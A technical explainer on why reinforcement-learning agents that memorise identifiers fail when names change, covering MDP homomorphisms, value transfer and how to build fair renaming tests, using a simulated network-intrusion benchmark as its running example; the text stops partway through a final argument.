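# Why reinforcement-learning agents that memorise names fail when the names change, and how to test for it

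## What changes and what stays the same when a task is renamed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The things in that environment usually have identifiers, such as network addresses, object labels, tool names, or action numbers. An identifier may reveal nothing about a thing's role, which is what the thing does in the task. But an agent that sees the same identifiers in every training episode can come to depend on them. This dependence is identifier binding if roles alone would have been enough to do the task.

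In a simulated office network, for example, an agent has to search for machines, gain access to some of them, and retrieve a file from one. After long training it succeeds every time. Then an administrator assigns new addresses to all the machines. The wiring, the access rules and the location of the file stay the same, so a plan such as "get into the database server and take the file" would still work, but the agent keeps searching until its time runs out. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of this kind, from winning every episode to winning none.

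Did that agent face a harder task, or the same one? The question has an exact answer, but it takes some notation.

### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the office network, a state might list the machines the agent knows about, the ones it controls and the files it has seen, and an action might be "search 10.0.0.7 from 10.0.0.4".

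A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Q∗(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

A value-based agent estimates Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the classic method, begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to s′, the update is

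Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and α is a small step size. Suppose the old estimate is 40, the step cost 1 (so r = −1), the best next action has an estimated value of 90, and γ = 0.9. The target is then −1 + 81 = 80. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 44.

The simplest implementation keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Tables soon become too large to be feasible. Ondřej and colleagues estimate that their eleven-machine scenario has about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ states. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, with weights θ, that estimates Q-values from a description of the state. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) describes the usual training procedure, gradient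 descent on the squared difference between the network's estimate Q(s, a; θ) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻). The weights θ⁻ belong to a target network, a copy of the main network that changes more slowly so that the target doesn't shift at every step. The agent stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from batches sampled from it.

The maximum in that target introduces a bias. The largest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so a DQN tends to overestimate the values of its actions. Double DQN (DDQN) uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value, so the same error is less likely to affect both steps. "Double" refers to this split. Ondřej and colleagues describe their DDQN agent as a DQN with a separate target network, but an ordinary DQN normally has one already.

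### When a renaming is cosmetic

Let g be a one-to-one map on names, so that every old identifier has exactly one new identifier and no two share one. Applied to a state, g rewrites every identifier in the description of the state; applied to an action, it rewrites the identifiers in the action. The renaming is cosmetic if, for all states and actions,

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

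and if action ga is available in gs exactly when a is available in s. That last clause matters in tasks such as the network one, where an agent can act only on machines it has already discovered.

van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use the same two equations to define an MDP with symmetries. Their standard example is a cart that must keep a pole upright. A pole falling to the left calls for the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the right, so the mirror has to act on the state and on the action together. Names behave in the same way. Say two machines, ash and elm, stand open to the agent, and ash holds the file. Retrieving from ash earns 100, retrieving from elm costs 10, and either choice ends the episode. Now swap the names. If g rewrote the state and left the action alone, "retrieve from ash" would go from earning 100 to costing 10,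 and the second equation would fail. With both rewritten, it holds.

Fresh names do not occur in the original task, so it is simplest to imagine one large MDP whose states include every admissible way of naming the machines, with each episode confined to a single naming. The map g then carries this large MDP onto itself, which makes it an automorphism in the vocabulary of *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023). One can also keep the old and new tasks separate and call g an isomorphism between two MDPs, without changing the algebra.

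### Why the best achievable value does not move

Under a cosmetic renaming, Q∗(gs, ga) = Q∗(s, a) for every state and action. The proof adapts one that Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, give for a simpler case, and it works by following value iteration. Value iteration computes Q∗ by starting from Q₀ = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying

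Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Qₖ(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

At k = 0 the claim is trivial, since both sides are zero. Suppose it holds at round k. For the renamed pair, the next round gives

Qₖ₊₁(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(u | gs, ga) max Qₖ(u, b)

with u running over all states and b over the actions available in u. Because g is one-to-one, each u is the renamed version gs′ of exactly one state s′, and each b is the renamed version ga′ of exactly one action available in s′. The sum therefore has the same terms if we write it over s′ and a′:

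Qₖ₊₁(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(gs′ | gs, ga) max Qₖ(gs′, ga′)

The two conditions on g give R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a). The assumption about round k gives Qₖ(gs′, ga′) = Qₖ(s′, a′). Substituting these equalities gives the formula for Qₖ₊₁(s, a), so the claim holds at round k + 1 and hence at every round. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, Qₖ converges to Q∗, so the equality also holds for Q∗. In a task with a fixed step limit, the same induction runs backwards from the last step and doesn't require convergence.

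For ash and elm, this means that retrieving from the machine with the file is worth 100 before and after the swap. The value of a state and action taken together is invariant. The list of action values in a state, written in the order ash, elm, changes from (100, −10) to (−10, 100). The entries swap along with the names, which is what equivariance means. A correct agent's choice of named action must also be equivariant. If its output stayed the same after the swap, it would retrieve from the wrong machine.

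Suppose a policy's inputs and outputs refer only to roles, such as "a machine under my control" or "the machine that holds the file". A state and its renamed copy give it the same input, so it makes the same abstract choice in both. Grounding, the step that turns an abstract choice into a concrete action on one named thing, then supplies the current name. Since Q∗ is equal across the two states, such a policy can be optimal under every naming. If several machines fit the same role equally well and have the same Q∗, grounding can pick any of them. For scores to match as well as values, the renamed episodes must also start from renamed versions of the same starting states, with the same frequencies, and have the same step limit.

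The proof concerns full states, but agents often see only part of the state. In the network task, the agent discovers machines and connections by exploring. If the file were at the same address in every training episode, an agent that remembered the address could skip some of the search. A role-reading policy could not, because it cannot tell apart two unsearched machines of the same visible type. The memoriser may therefore do better than the role-reader on the training names, and part of what it loses after a renaming is a shortcut that the role-reader never had. The claim that a role-reading policy loses nothing is exact only if the roles it reads include everything in the state that bears on future reward.

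### Homomorphisms, and why bisimulation is too narrow

The equality above is a special case of an older theory. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) wanted to shrink large MDPs by removing redundancy, including redundancy created by symmetry. They used an MDP homomorphism, which maps a task onto a smaller abstract task. It sends each state s to an abstract state σ(s) and each action a to an abstract action αₛ(a), where the subscript means that the action map may depend on the state. The reward of a state-action pair must equal the reward of its abstract pair. The probability of moving from one abstract state to another must equal the total probability, in the original task, of moving into the group of states that map to the second.

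*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates two theorems that follow from this. The first is that state-action pairs that map to the same abstract pair have the same optimal Q-value. The second is that an optimal policy for the abstract task becomes an optimal policy for the original task when each abstract action's probability is divided equally among the concrete actions it represents. For a cosmetic renaming, the abstract task treats states or actions that differ only in name as the same.

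Ravindran and Barto extended the framework in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, which groups states by stochastic bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if each action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of states. Actions are matched by label, so "up" in one state is compared with "up" in the other.

Bisimulation is too strict a comparison for renaming. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) shows this with a two-by-two grid that has a goal in one corner. The two squares next to the goal mirror each other, but the agent reaches the goal by moving up from one and right from the other. Bisimulation therefore keeps them separate, and the grid still has four states. A homomorphism may match "up" in one square with "right" in the other,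 so it merges the two squares and leaves three states. Similarly, "retrieve from ash" is rewarded under one naming and penalised under the other, so bisimulation separates two states that differ only in which is called ash and which is called elm.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) states that a homomorphism whose action map must leave every label unchanged is a bisimulation. Bisimulation metrics, which replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states, have the same restriction. Some deep-learning methods use these metrics to shape an agent's features. According to *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022), they cannot represent symmetries of the environment, but a variant called lax bisimulation can, because it lets an action in one state match a differently labelled action in another. Lax bisimulation is the same relation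 as the MDP homomorphism. So a method that gives bisimilar states similar features does not protect against renamed actions unless it also matches actions by what they do.

Value-based networks sometimes find such symmetries without help. Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN to navigate a maze and compared its internal features across pairs of places. Pairs that a homomorphism treats as equivalent had similar features, while pairs that only shared a best action did not. This is encouraging, but the equivalent places were all in the maze the network had trained on, whereas it has never had to estimate the value of a state with new names.

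### Fresh, permuted, misleading and reordered names

Many changes satisfy the equations for a cosmetic renaming, and some are harder for an agent than others. Fresh names are identifiers that never appeared in training, as when ash and elm become oak and fir. An agent with a table has no entry for them. Permuted names are training identifiers that now belong to other things, such as ash and elm after they swap. The agent may have an entry for a permuted name, but it may be the wrong one. An agent could cope with one of these changes and fail on the other, so its performance on permuted names can't be inferred from its score on fresh ones.

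A misleading name suggests a role that the thing does not have, such as "printer" for a database server. To an agent that began training with no knowledge of words, "printer" is a string like any other, and it misleads only if it meant something else in training. A language model has already read a great deal about printers, so the label can mislead it before any training on the task. The equations do not capture this difference because they describe only the task, not what the agent has read.

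Reordering a list changes only the sequence in which the agent sees the items, and every name stays attached to the same item. Zhou and colleagues treat this simpler case. Their simulated robot arm moves cubes and flips switches, and its input lists the objects in an arbitrary order. Its actions are arm movements, which do not refer to the list, so reordering the list does not change the best action. But if an agent chooses by position, as in "take option 3", the position is itself an identifier, and reordering the options renames the actions.

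Renaming can also accidentally move equivalent actions to different places in the list of valid actions. Ondřej and colleagues point out that this can happen when addresses change, and they suggest it as a likely reason why one of their language-model agents finished its episodes at a different pace under new addresses. They did not test this explanation separately.

### When names carry information

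Some identifiers carry information about the network's structure. Machines whose addresses share the same first part, or prefix, belong to the same subnet, a block of the network whose members can usually reach one another directly. In the network that Ondřej and colleagues simulate, traffic flows freely within a subnet, but a firewall lets the ordinary machines reach only three servers in the other subnet. Prefixes also appear in the agent's actions, because it can search a whole subnet at once.

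Suppose a renaming moves one server to an address with a different prefix without changing the wiring. If the simulator uses prefixes to decide who can reach whom, the transition probabilities have changed and the first equation fails. A search of the old subnet would also no longer find the server. If the simulator keeps the old connections regardless of prefix, the equations may still hold for the full state, but the agent has lost a valid clue about connections it has not yet explored. A drop in score after either change would not show identifier binding.

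An address change is therefore cosmetic only if machines that shared a subnet still share one afterwards. Most random shuffles fail this condition. The simulated network has two internal subnets of five machines each, so its ten addresses can be assigned in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, of which only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800, or one in 126, keep each subnet's members together. Ondřej and colleagues state that the same logical constraints apply across their address assignments, with different concrete values, as a cosmetic change requires. Scrambling port numbers would remove evidence about what a machine is for, because ports have conventional meanings, such as 22 for remote login.

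### Two meanings of "representation collapse"

Researchers use the phrase "representation collapse" for two different things. Ondřej and colleagues apply it to a policy that, under new names, stays stuck in the early phase of the task and keeps searching without gaining access or retrieving anything. They infer this from action profiles, which show the share of each action type at each step among the episodes still running. They are describing the policy's behaviour and guessing at its cause.

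In the deep-learning literature, the phrase describes the features inside a network. Lyle and colleagues use it for agents whose features, across all states, shrink into a space of few dimensions or even to zero. They observed this during training, mainly in games where rewards are rare. In *iQRL*, Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues (2024) distinguish complete collapse from dimensional collapse. In complete collapse, the encoder (the part of the network that turns observations into features) gives the same output for every observation. In dimensional collapse, the outputs vary but span fewer dimensions than they could. Scannell and colleagues note that dimensional collapse is not necessarily harmful, since a compact description is often the aim.

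The two meanings can even conflict. When Ondřej and colleagues plotted their DDQN agent's encodings of the same scenario under four address ranges, the points formed four separate clusters. The encoder kept too much variety by separating states that differed only in their addresses. Nobody measured whether the layers after the encoder lost variety.

A representation failure occurs when the agent's internal encoding no longer matches a renamed state to the original. Feature collapse is a loss of variety in a network's internal features, so that different states get similar features. Some loss of variety is desirable when a task is renamed. An encoder for a role-reading policy should give the same features to "ash holds the file" and "elm holds the file" if only the names differ. The loss becomes feature collapse when "file found" and "file not found" also get similar features.

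## Where names enter a value-based agent and why its values fail to transfer

Tracing one identifier through an agent's code, from the state description to the chosen action, shows whether the agent can depend on names. In a value-based agent, the identifier can affect the choice in four places, and one agent may have several of them. The DDQN agent of Ondřej and colleagues, for instance, takes as input a text that includes the addresses and has one output unit per concrete action. Their plain DQN agent scores each available action from twelve numbers, none of which is an address.

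### Four places to inspect

| Place | What to check | With fresh names | With permuted names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table keys | Print some keys and look for names in them | No entry exists, so every action has its starting value | The lookup may succeed and return another thing's value |
| Encoding of the state | Encode a state and its renamed copy, and compare the two vectors | The vector uses inputs that never varied in training, or lies away from the training states | The vector looks familiar, but trained weights apply to the wrong things |
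| Output layer | List the action that each unit stands for | No unit exists, so the program must reuse an old one or add an untrained one | Each unit keeps its trained weights while its name refers to something else |
| Order of the candidate list | Shuffle the available actions and see whether the agent still picks the same one | Items can change position if the program sorts by name | Each name keeps its sorted position but belongs to another thing |

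An agent that stores its values in a table can do worse with permuted names than with fresh ones. Suppose the file's location is hidden, so the agent sees the same description before and after ash and elm swap names. The table still gives 100 for retrieving from ash, which now carries a penalty of 10, and the lookup gives no sign of a problem. With fresh names, all the actions tie. The usual code for finding a maximum then returns the first item in the list, so the agent makes an arbitrary choice and repeats it whenever the same state recurs.

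The simplest way to encode names for a network is one-hot encoding, where each known name has its own input, which is 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise. A new name has to use an input that was 0 throughout training. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on that input still have their random starting values.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves a consequence of this for a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The network's output, averaged over random starting weights and training samples, is the same for any two strings of unseen symbols, however long it trains. The proof shows that swapping the inputs of the unseen symbols leaves this average unchanged. The training data never use those inputs, so training proceeds as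 before, and the random starting weights are equally likely in either arrangement.

Suppose the task is to output +1 for a repeated symbol, such as AA, and −1 for two different ones, such as AB. If a network's average output for unseen strings is a, its expected squared error is at least (a − 1)² on repeated symbols and (a + 1)² on different ones. Whatever a is, at least one of these errors is 1 or more, so on that kind of string the network does no better than one that always outputs 0. Weights that solve the task exist, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out, but training does not find them.

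The theorem covers supervised learning on strings made entirely of replaceable symbols. The argument seems to apply to Q-learning too, because its targets also come only from states with training names. But a state description usually contains more than names. If it also lists open services or access rights, the network can still use those, although the untrained weights for the new names add noise.

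A text encoder behaves less predictably. A new address changes only a few characters, which may change the vector a little or a lot depending on the encoder. The layers that estimate values have not been trained on the new vector.

The output layer can turn a fresh name into a permuted one. If unit 17 stood for "search ash" and the program now assigns it to "search oak", the network applies ash's old weights to oak. Using a spare unit for oak avoids this, but that unit starts untrained. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a related difficulty in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In their analysis of very wide transformers early in training, the error on the trivial task of copying an unseen symbol to the output does not fall. Masking, which removes the actions that are unavailable in the current state, doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't change the ranking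 of the remaining actions.

Names can affect an agent through the order of its candidate list, which is easy to overlook. In an alphabetical list, ash comes before elm. If the file is on ash, and ash is renamed oak and elm is renamed fir, the machine with the file moves from first place to second. An agent that still outputs "option 1" picks the other machine, even if its network never receives the names. An agent that scores each candidate separately with the same network doesn't have this problem, except when scores tie.

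Some uses of names are harmless. An agent needs the current name to carry out its choice, and it may keep a list of the machines it has already searched in the episode. After a renaming, that list fills up with the new names. The plain DQN agent of Ondřej and colleagues tracks past searches this way to avoid repeating them.

### Why training does not remove the dependence

Suppose every training episode uses the same names. We can then turn any policy that depends on roles into one that depends on names and acts identically, by replacing each role with the name of the thing that has it. The two policies visit the same states, take the same actions and earn the same reward. If their Q-values also agree on every step in the replay buffer, their training error is the same too, so more training doesn't favour either one.

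Which dependence the agent acquires therefore depends on how it learns. An invented calculation with ash and elm makes this concrete. Let the agent estimate the value of retrieving from a machine as

Q = b + u × (1 if the file is visibly there) + v × (1 if the machine's name is ash)

In training, the file is always on ash. Retrieving from ash is worth 100 and retrieving from elm is worth −10, so b must be −10 and u + v must be 110. Any u and v that sum to 110 fit these values perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so each ends at 55.

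If the machines are renamed so that oak holds the file and fir does not, the agent's estimates for them are 45 and −10. It still chooses correctly, but it undervalues the right action by more than half. If ash and elm swap names instead, the agent estimates 45 for both, ash because of its name and elm because it holds the file, so it has no preference between them.

The result also depends on the size of the inputs. If the name input is 2 instead of 1, its weight grows twice as fast, and training ends with u = 22 and v = 44. After the swap, the estimate is 78 for ash and 12 for elm, so the agent picks the wrong machine. With oak and fir, it would still choose correctly, with estimates of 12 and −10. Both versions score perfectly in training and with fresh names, so only permuting the names reveals the difference.

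A deep network may also come to rely on the name because it is often available directly, while a role such as "the server that can reach the outside" may combine several facts that the agent discovers at different times. Q-learning may increase this reliance. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, argues that deep reinforcement-learning agents are prone to memorisation because their early prediction targets lack structure. Those targets come partly from the agent's own untrained estimates. Tool-using language models learn related shortcuts. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports growing "symbolic anchoring" during supervised fine-tuning, and *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests for reliance on names by renaming the actions.

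An older experiment went further and made names the only thing an agent could learn from. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested agents on text adventure games, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands such as "open trap". The baseline agent encoded the descriptions and commands with trainable recurrent networks and estimated a Q-value for each valid command. A second version replaced these encoders with a hash function, which turns each text into a number, and used that number to generate a fixed random vector. Two descriptions that differed by one word got unrelated vectors, so each text was only an identifier.

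They trained both versions on 12 games, with three runs per game. At the end of training, the hashed version averaged 0.25 of the maximum possible score and the text-reading version 0.21. Their best scores at any point were almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.38. Hashing nearly doubled the final score in *Pentari*, from 26.5 to 51.9. It did worse only in *Zork I*, with 35.5 against 39.4. A third version, which read the commands but saw only the name of the current location, averaged 0.12. To score well, the agent had to tell situations apart without necessarily understanding the descriptions.

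Yao and colleagues trained and scored each agent in the same game, so they did not test renaming. Their results support the claim that an agent rewarded in a fixed world need not learn more than identifiers. The set-up also favoured memorisation, since the agent chose from a short list of valid commands and most games were deterministic. When they varied the games' random seeds between episodes, the two versions still scored about the same, around 17% of the maximum.

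The text-reading agent did not transfer well either. Yao and colleagues froze the encoders from *Zork I* and retrained the rest of the network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The hashed version scored about 0.3 out of 7, and the text-reading version scored less. The hashed version was effectively learning from scratch, because its vectors were random. A version that had also learned to infer which command led from one description to the next reached about 1. In a plot of the text-reading agent's features, unseen *Zork I* states fell in a separate region from familiar ones, even when their descriptions had similar meanings. An agent that reads meaningful text therefore doesn't necessarily learn features that follow its meaning.

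A follow-up, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), found that relying on identifiers alone lowers an agent's score even when the game doesn't change. It tested six games in which the current description often leaves out something important. Adding a hash of the player's location and surroundings to the text-reading agent raised the average normalised score from 0.28 to 0.36, but removing the text encoder and keeping the hashes lowered it to 0.21. An agent given only hashes of the game's true internal state did hardly better, at 0.22. Gu and colleagues explain that a hash of the whole state gives two nearly identical situations nothing in common, so the agent has to learn each from scratch. In the 2021 study, the description, inventory and location had separate hashes, so two states with the same inventory still shared part of their encoding. Identifiers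 can help an agent tell states apart, but relying on them more makes it less able to apply what it learns in one state to another, even within training.

### How a trained agent can score below random play

An agent whose learned values become useless under new names can do much worse than random play. An invented task, with no published experiment behind it, shows why. The task has three stages, each with four actions. One action leads to the next stage, and the others change nothing. The agent has ten steps to complete all three stages.

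A random player advances with probability 1/4 at every step and wins if it advances at least three times in ten. The probability of fewer than three successes is

(3/4)¹⁰ + 10 × (1/4) × (3/4)⁹ + 45 × (1/4)² × (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.056 + 0.188 + 0.282 = 0.526

so random play wins 47.4% of the time.

A greedy frozen policy whose values carry no information about the renamed actions has a 1/4 chance of choosing the right action first in each stage. If that choice is wrong, neither the state nor the values change, so the agent repeats it until its steps run out. It wins only if its first choice is right in all three stages, which has probability (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. If the renaming moves every correct action to a different label and the agent keeps its old preferences, it never wins.

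A third player also knows nothing about the actions but never repeats one that has failed. It needs between one and four steps per stage, each number equally likely. Only four of the 64 combinations total more than ten steps, so it wins 60 times out of 64, or 93.8%. Since all three players start with equally little knowledge of the actions, the difference between 1.6% and 93.8% comes from how they respond to failure.

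The same arithmetic gives the accuracy a frozen policy needs to match random play. If its top choice is right with probability q in each stage, independently, it wins with probability q³, so q must be about 0.78. An agent that picks the right action with probability 2/3 in each stage wins only about 30% of the time. This is worse than random play, so its score would suggest that it had learned nothing useful. In real tasks the penalty may be smaller, because a wrong action often changes the state by revealing something new.

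Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, observed this kind of repetition in a trained network. They had an agent classify images of clothing by guessing repeatedly. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the agent tries again with the same image, while a right guess ends the episode. Their DQN agent learned the training images, but on a new image it either guessed correctly at once or gave the same wrong answer at every step. Two variants did better on new images and no worse on the training images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

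They attribute the problem to the behaviour that training rewards. In every training episode the agent can know the right answer, so the best policy commits to it, and the agent gets no practice at acting under doubt. On new images the agent is uncertain, and a good policy would use each failed guess as evidence about the right label. An agent without memory can't do that, so its best policy is to guess at random, choosing likelier labels more often. New names put an agent in a similar position. It can see which machines are available, but its training gives it no reliable way to tell which old value belongs to which machine.

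Ghosh and colleagues also trained an agent on 50 levels of a maze game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving them from Q-values. Its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. The new mazes differed in layout, which is a harder change than renaming, but the result shows that trained agents can do worse than random play outside toy calculations, even when they aren't value-based.

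### Evidence that value-based networks find symmetries

A network does not have to memorise. In the shortcut argument, the outcome depends on the learning process, which may also favour general features. The maze study by Halvagal and colleagues is evidence that Q-learning sometimes favours them. They modelled the maze on one used to study mice, with six two-way choices between the start and the goal. The agent saw the maze from above, could move in four directions, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 200 steps.

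Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN and one with PPO. Both had the same encoder of two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and differed only in their output layers. After both networks had solved the maze, the researchers recorded the features of every state at each layer and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then averaged the similarity separately over pairs of states that are equivalent under a homomorphism and over pairs with the same best action.

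The DQN network grouped equivalent states rather than states with the same best action, and the PPO network did the reverse. The two groupings differ substantially, since only 2.4% of all pairs of states were equivalent under the homomorphism, while 30% shared a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which explains some of the remaining similarity by action in the DQN network. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent, so the homomorphism cannot account for PPO's grouping.

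DQN also learns from a replay buffer, whereas PPO learns from the current policy's own play. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, SARSA(n), which estimates values like DQN but learns from current play like PPO. They trained all three on a smaller maze with four levels of choices. SARSA(n) grouped states as DQN did, which suggests that learning values causes the grouping. In the cart-and-pole task and the video game *Pong*, they could compare only mirror images. DQN again represented these as more alike than random pairs, though only slightly in *Pong*.

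They then looked for a practical benefit by training agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replacing the output layer, and continuing training on another game. Compared with agents trained only on the second game, DQN's average score was higher in five of the six pairings and PPO's was lower in five of six. DQN's best result was in *Breakout* after *Space Invaders*, where it scored 5.45 compared with 4.15 without the earlier training. Its only lower score was in *Pong* after *Space Invaders*, two games whose symmetries run along different axes, where it scored 5.89 compared with 11.78.

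The transfer evidence is weak because each condition had three runs and several differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Halvagal and colleagues themselves call the link between symmetry and transfer a correlation. Their design also differs from a renaming test in two important ways. They replaced the output layer, which removed one of the places where old action names could have caused harm, and their agents kept learning in the new game, whereas a greedy frozen policy has to work immediately. They also did not test for equivariance, which a renamed action requires.

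### Why a learned symmetry may stop at the training names

Halvagal and colleagues suggest that DQN groups equivalent states because it learns to encode values, and equivalent states in this maze have the same value. If so, the network comes to represent two states similarly because training moved its value estimates for both towards the same number. Training has not yet adjusted the estimates for a state with a new name. Q∗ is still equal across the two namings because the task is the same, but the network can only learn this equality from experience or have it built into its architecture.

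An image classifier can be accurate on rotated images without having learned a general rule for rotation. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits in four orientations and compared it with a network whose first layer had rotation symmetry built in. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% and 94.6% respectively. The researchers then measured whether the pixels each network relied on turned with the digit. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the network with built-in symmetry scored 1.00 and the ordinary one 0.17. The ordinary network had learned separate features for each orientation that led to the same answers, and its invariance quickly became unreliable when the input images changed. An agent could likewise learn separate features for each training name and give all those names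 the right values, but learn nothing that applies to a new name.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this more directly. They trained networks on nine digits in eight orientations and on the tenth in all of those orientations except upright. The networks could have learned from the other nine that rotating a digit doesn't change which digit it is. Yet three common architectures all did far worse on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

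Perin and Deny explain both results with a theory of very wide networks. Such a network succeeds when different classes are far apart and the transformed copies of each class are close together, so that a missing view lies near known views of the same object. The network interpolates between those known views instead of applying a rule about rotation. Under this theory, names are a hard case. A digit turned by 20 degrees lies between one turned by 10 and one turned by 30, but nothing lies between ash and elm, and a one-hot encoding puts all names equally far apart. A text encoding places addresses with similar spelling near each other, but those addresses may have different roles.

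The architecture can change this. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer, with only its last layer trained, can learn rules about symbols and apply them to symbols it has never seen. Their bound on its error has one part that shrinks with the number of training examples n and another proportional to √(1/ρ), where ρ measures the variety of symbols. If the most common replaceable symbol occurs in a fraction p of the examples of some pattern, ρ is at most 1/p. With a single fixed naming, the same names occur every time, so p = 1 and ρ = 1. More episodes then increase n but don't reduce the second part of the bound.

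## How to build a fair renaming test

An agent that has learned roles and an agent that has memorised names can have the same training score. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the names, keep the task the same, and run the frozen agent again. Keeping the task the same takes the most care. If renaming also hides a clue, reorders a list or breaks a rule in the simulator, the score can fall for reasons unrelated to memorised names.

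### List the names and check what they reveal

The first step is to list every name that the agent receives or sends. The list can be long, as it is for NetSecGame, the simulator that Ondřej and colleagues used. *NetSecGame Architecture*, by the simulator's developer, the Stratosphere IPS laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague, divides an agent's view of the network into six parts: the networks it knows, the machines it knows, the machines it controls, and the services, files and firewall blocks it has found. Addresses occur in all six parts and in every action, since even a search specifies the machine it starts from and the network it covers.

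Other names are easier to overlook. The goal description may contain an address in plain text, and the simulator keeps a log on each machine of what agents did there. In the example configuration on the overview page of Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame*, the agent has to retrieve a file called DataFromServer1. Changing the addresses doesn't change that name, so an agent that relies on it could pass a test that changes only addresses.

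The next step is to check whether any name carries information about the task. A quick way is to search the simulator's code for places where it sorts names, compares prefixes or does arithmetic on addresses. The source code on the reference page of Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame* contains a clear example. At the start of an episode, the simulator gives the agent the addresses of its own network and the networks directly before and after it in the numbering. If the second subnet is one of these neighbours, a renaming that moves it away from the agent's own network removes it from the starting list and makes the task harder. According to a comment in the code, this shortcut is wrong and should be removed. As long as it remains, a fair renaming has to preserve the distance between subnets.

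Even that is not quite enough, because the simulator adds only private networks, and 10.0.0.0 has no private network directly below it. So an agent that starts there has one fewer network to search.

### Choose and hold out the new names

A full test includes both fresh and permuted names. Permuted names need a check, because a random reassignment leaves one name in its old place on average, however many names there are. The tester should count how many names moved and make sure the names of the machines on the usual winning route have changed.

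A fair test holds out whole assignments, each a complete set of names for everything in the task. Names from one assignment always occur together in training, so if a supposedly fresh assignment contains even one name from training, the agent may treat the situation as the familiar one, and the test mixes two kinds of renaming. The tester also needs separate assignments for choosing settings such as the length of training, because an assignment used to select the best version of an agent can no longer serve as a test of it.

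Spelling matters if the agent reads names as text. Ondřej and colleagues' five training assignments included the ranges 10.7.43.0 and 10.0.45.0. A test range of 10.0.46.0 may be almost the same as these to a text encoder, while 172.30.200.0 may not. A good test includes names at several distances from the training names.

### Write the translator

The easiest way to rename a task is to leave the simulator unchanged and put a translator between it and the agent. If ash is renamed oak, the simulator reports that ash is open and the agent reads that oak is open. The agent answers "retrieve from oak", and the translator passes on "retrieve from ash". *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* uses this kind of translator to rename the actions of language-model agents.

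The translator has to cover everything in the inventory, including error messages and the list of available actions. Several mistakes are easy to make:

- It must replace all names at once. To swap ash and elm, a program that first changes every ash to elm and then every elm to ash ends up with two machines called ash.
- It must match whole names. Otherwise a rule for 10.0.0.1 also changes the first part of 10.0.0.10.
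- With fresh names, it must reject the old ones. If "retrieve from ash" still works, a memorising agent can carry on as before.

The tester can check the renaming in two ways without a trained agent. First, translating any message into the new names and back should return the original. Second, the tester can record a winning episode under the old names, rename each action, and replay the actions in the renamed task with the same random seed. The replay should win in the same number of steps with the same rewards.

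### Why the result is about the policy

A cosmetic renaming leaves the best achievable value unchanged, but that alone does not explain a lower score from a trained policy. A short argument shows what the score measures. Write π(a | s) for the trained policy and g for the renaming. Define a relabelled policy for the original task:

π_g(a | s) = π(ga | gs)

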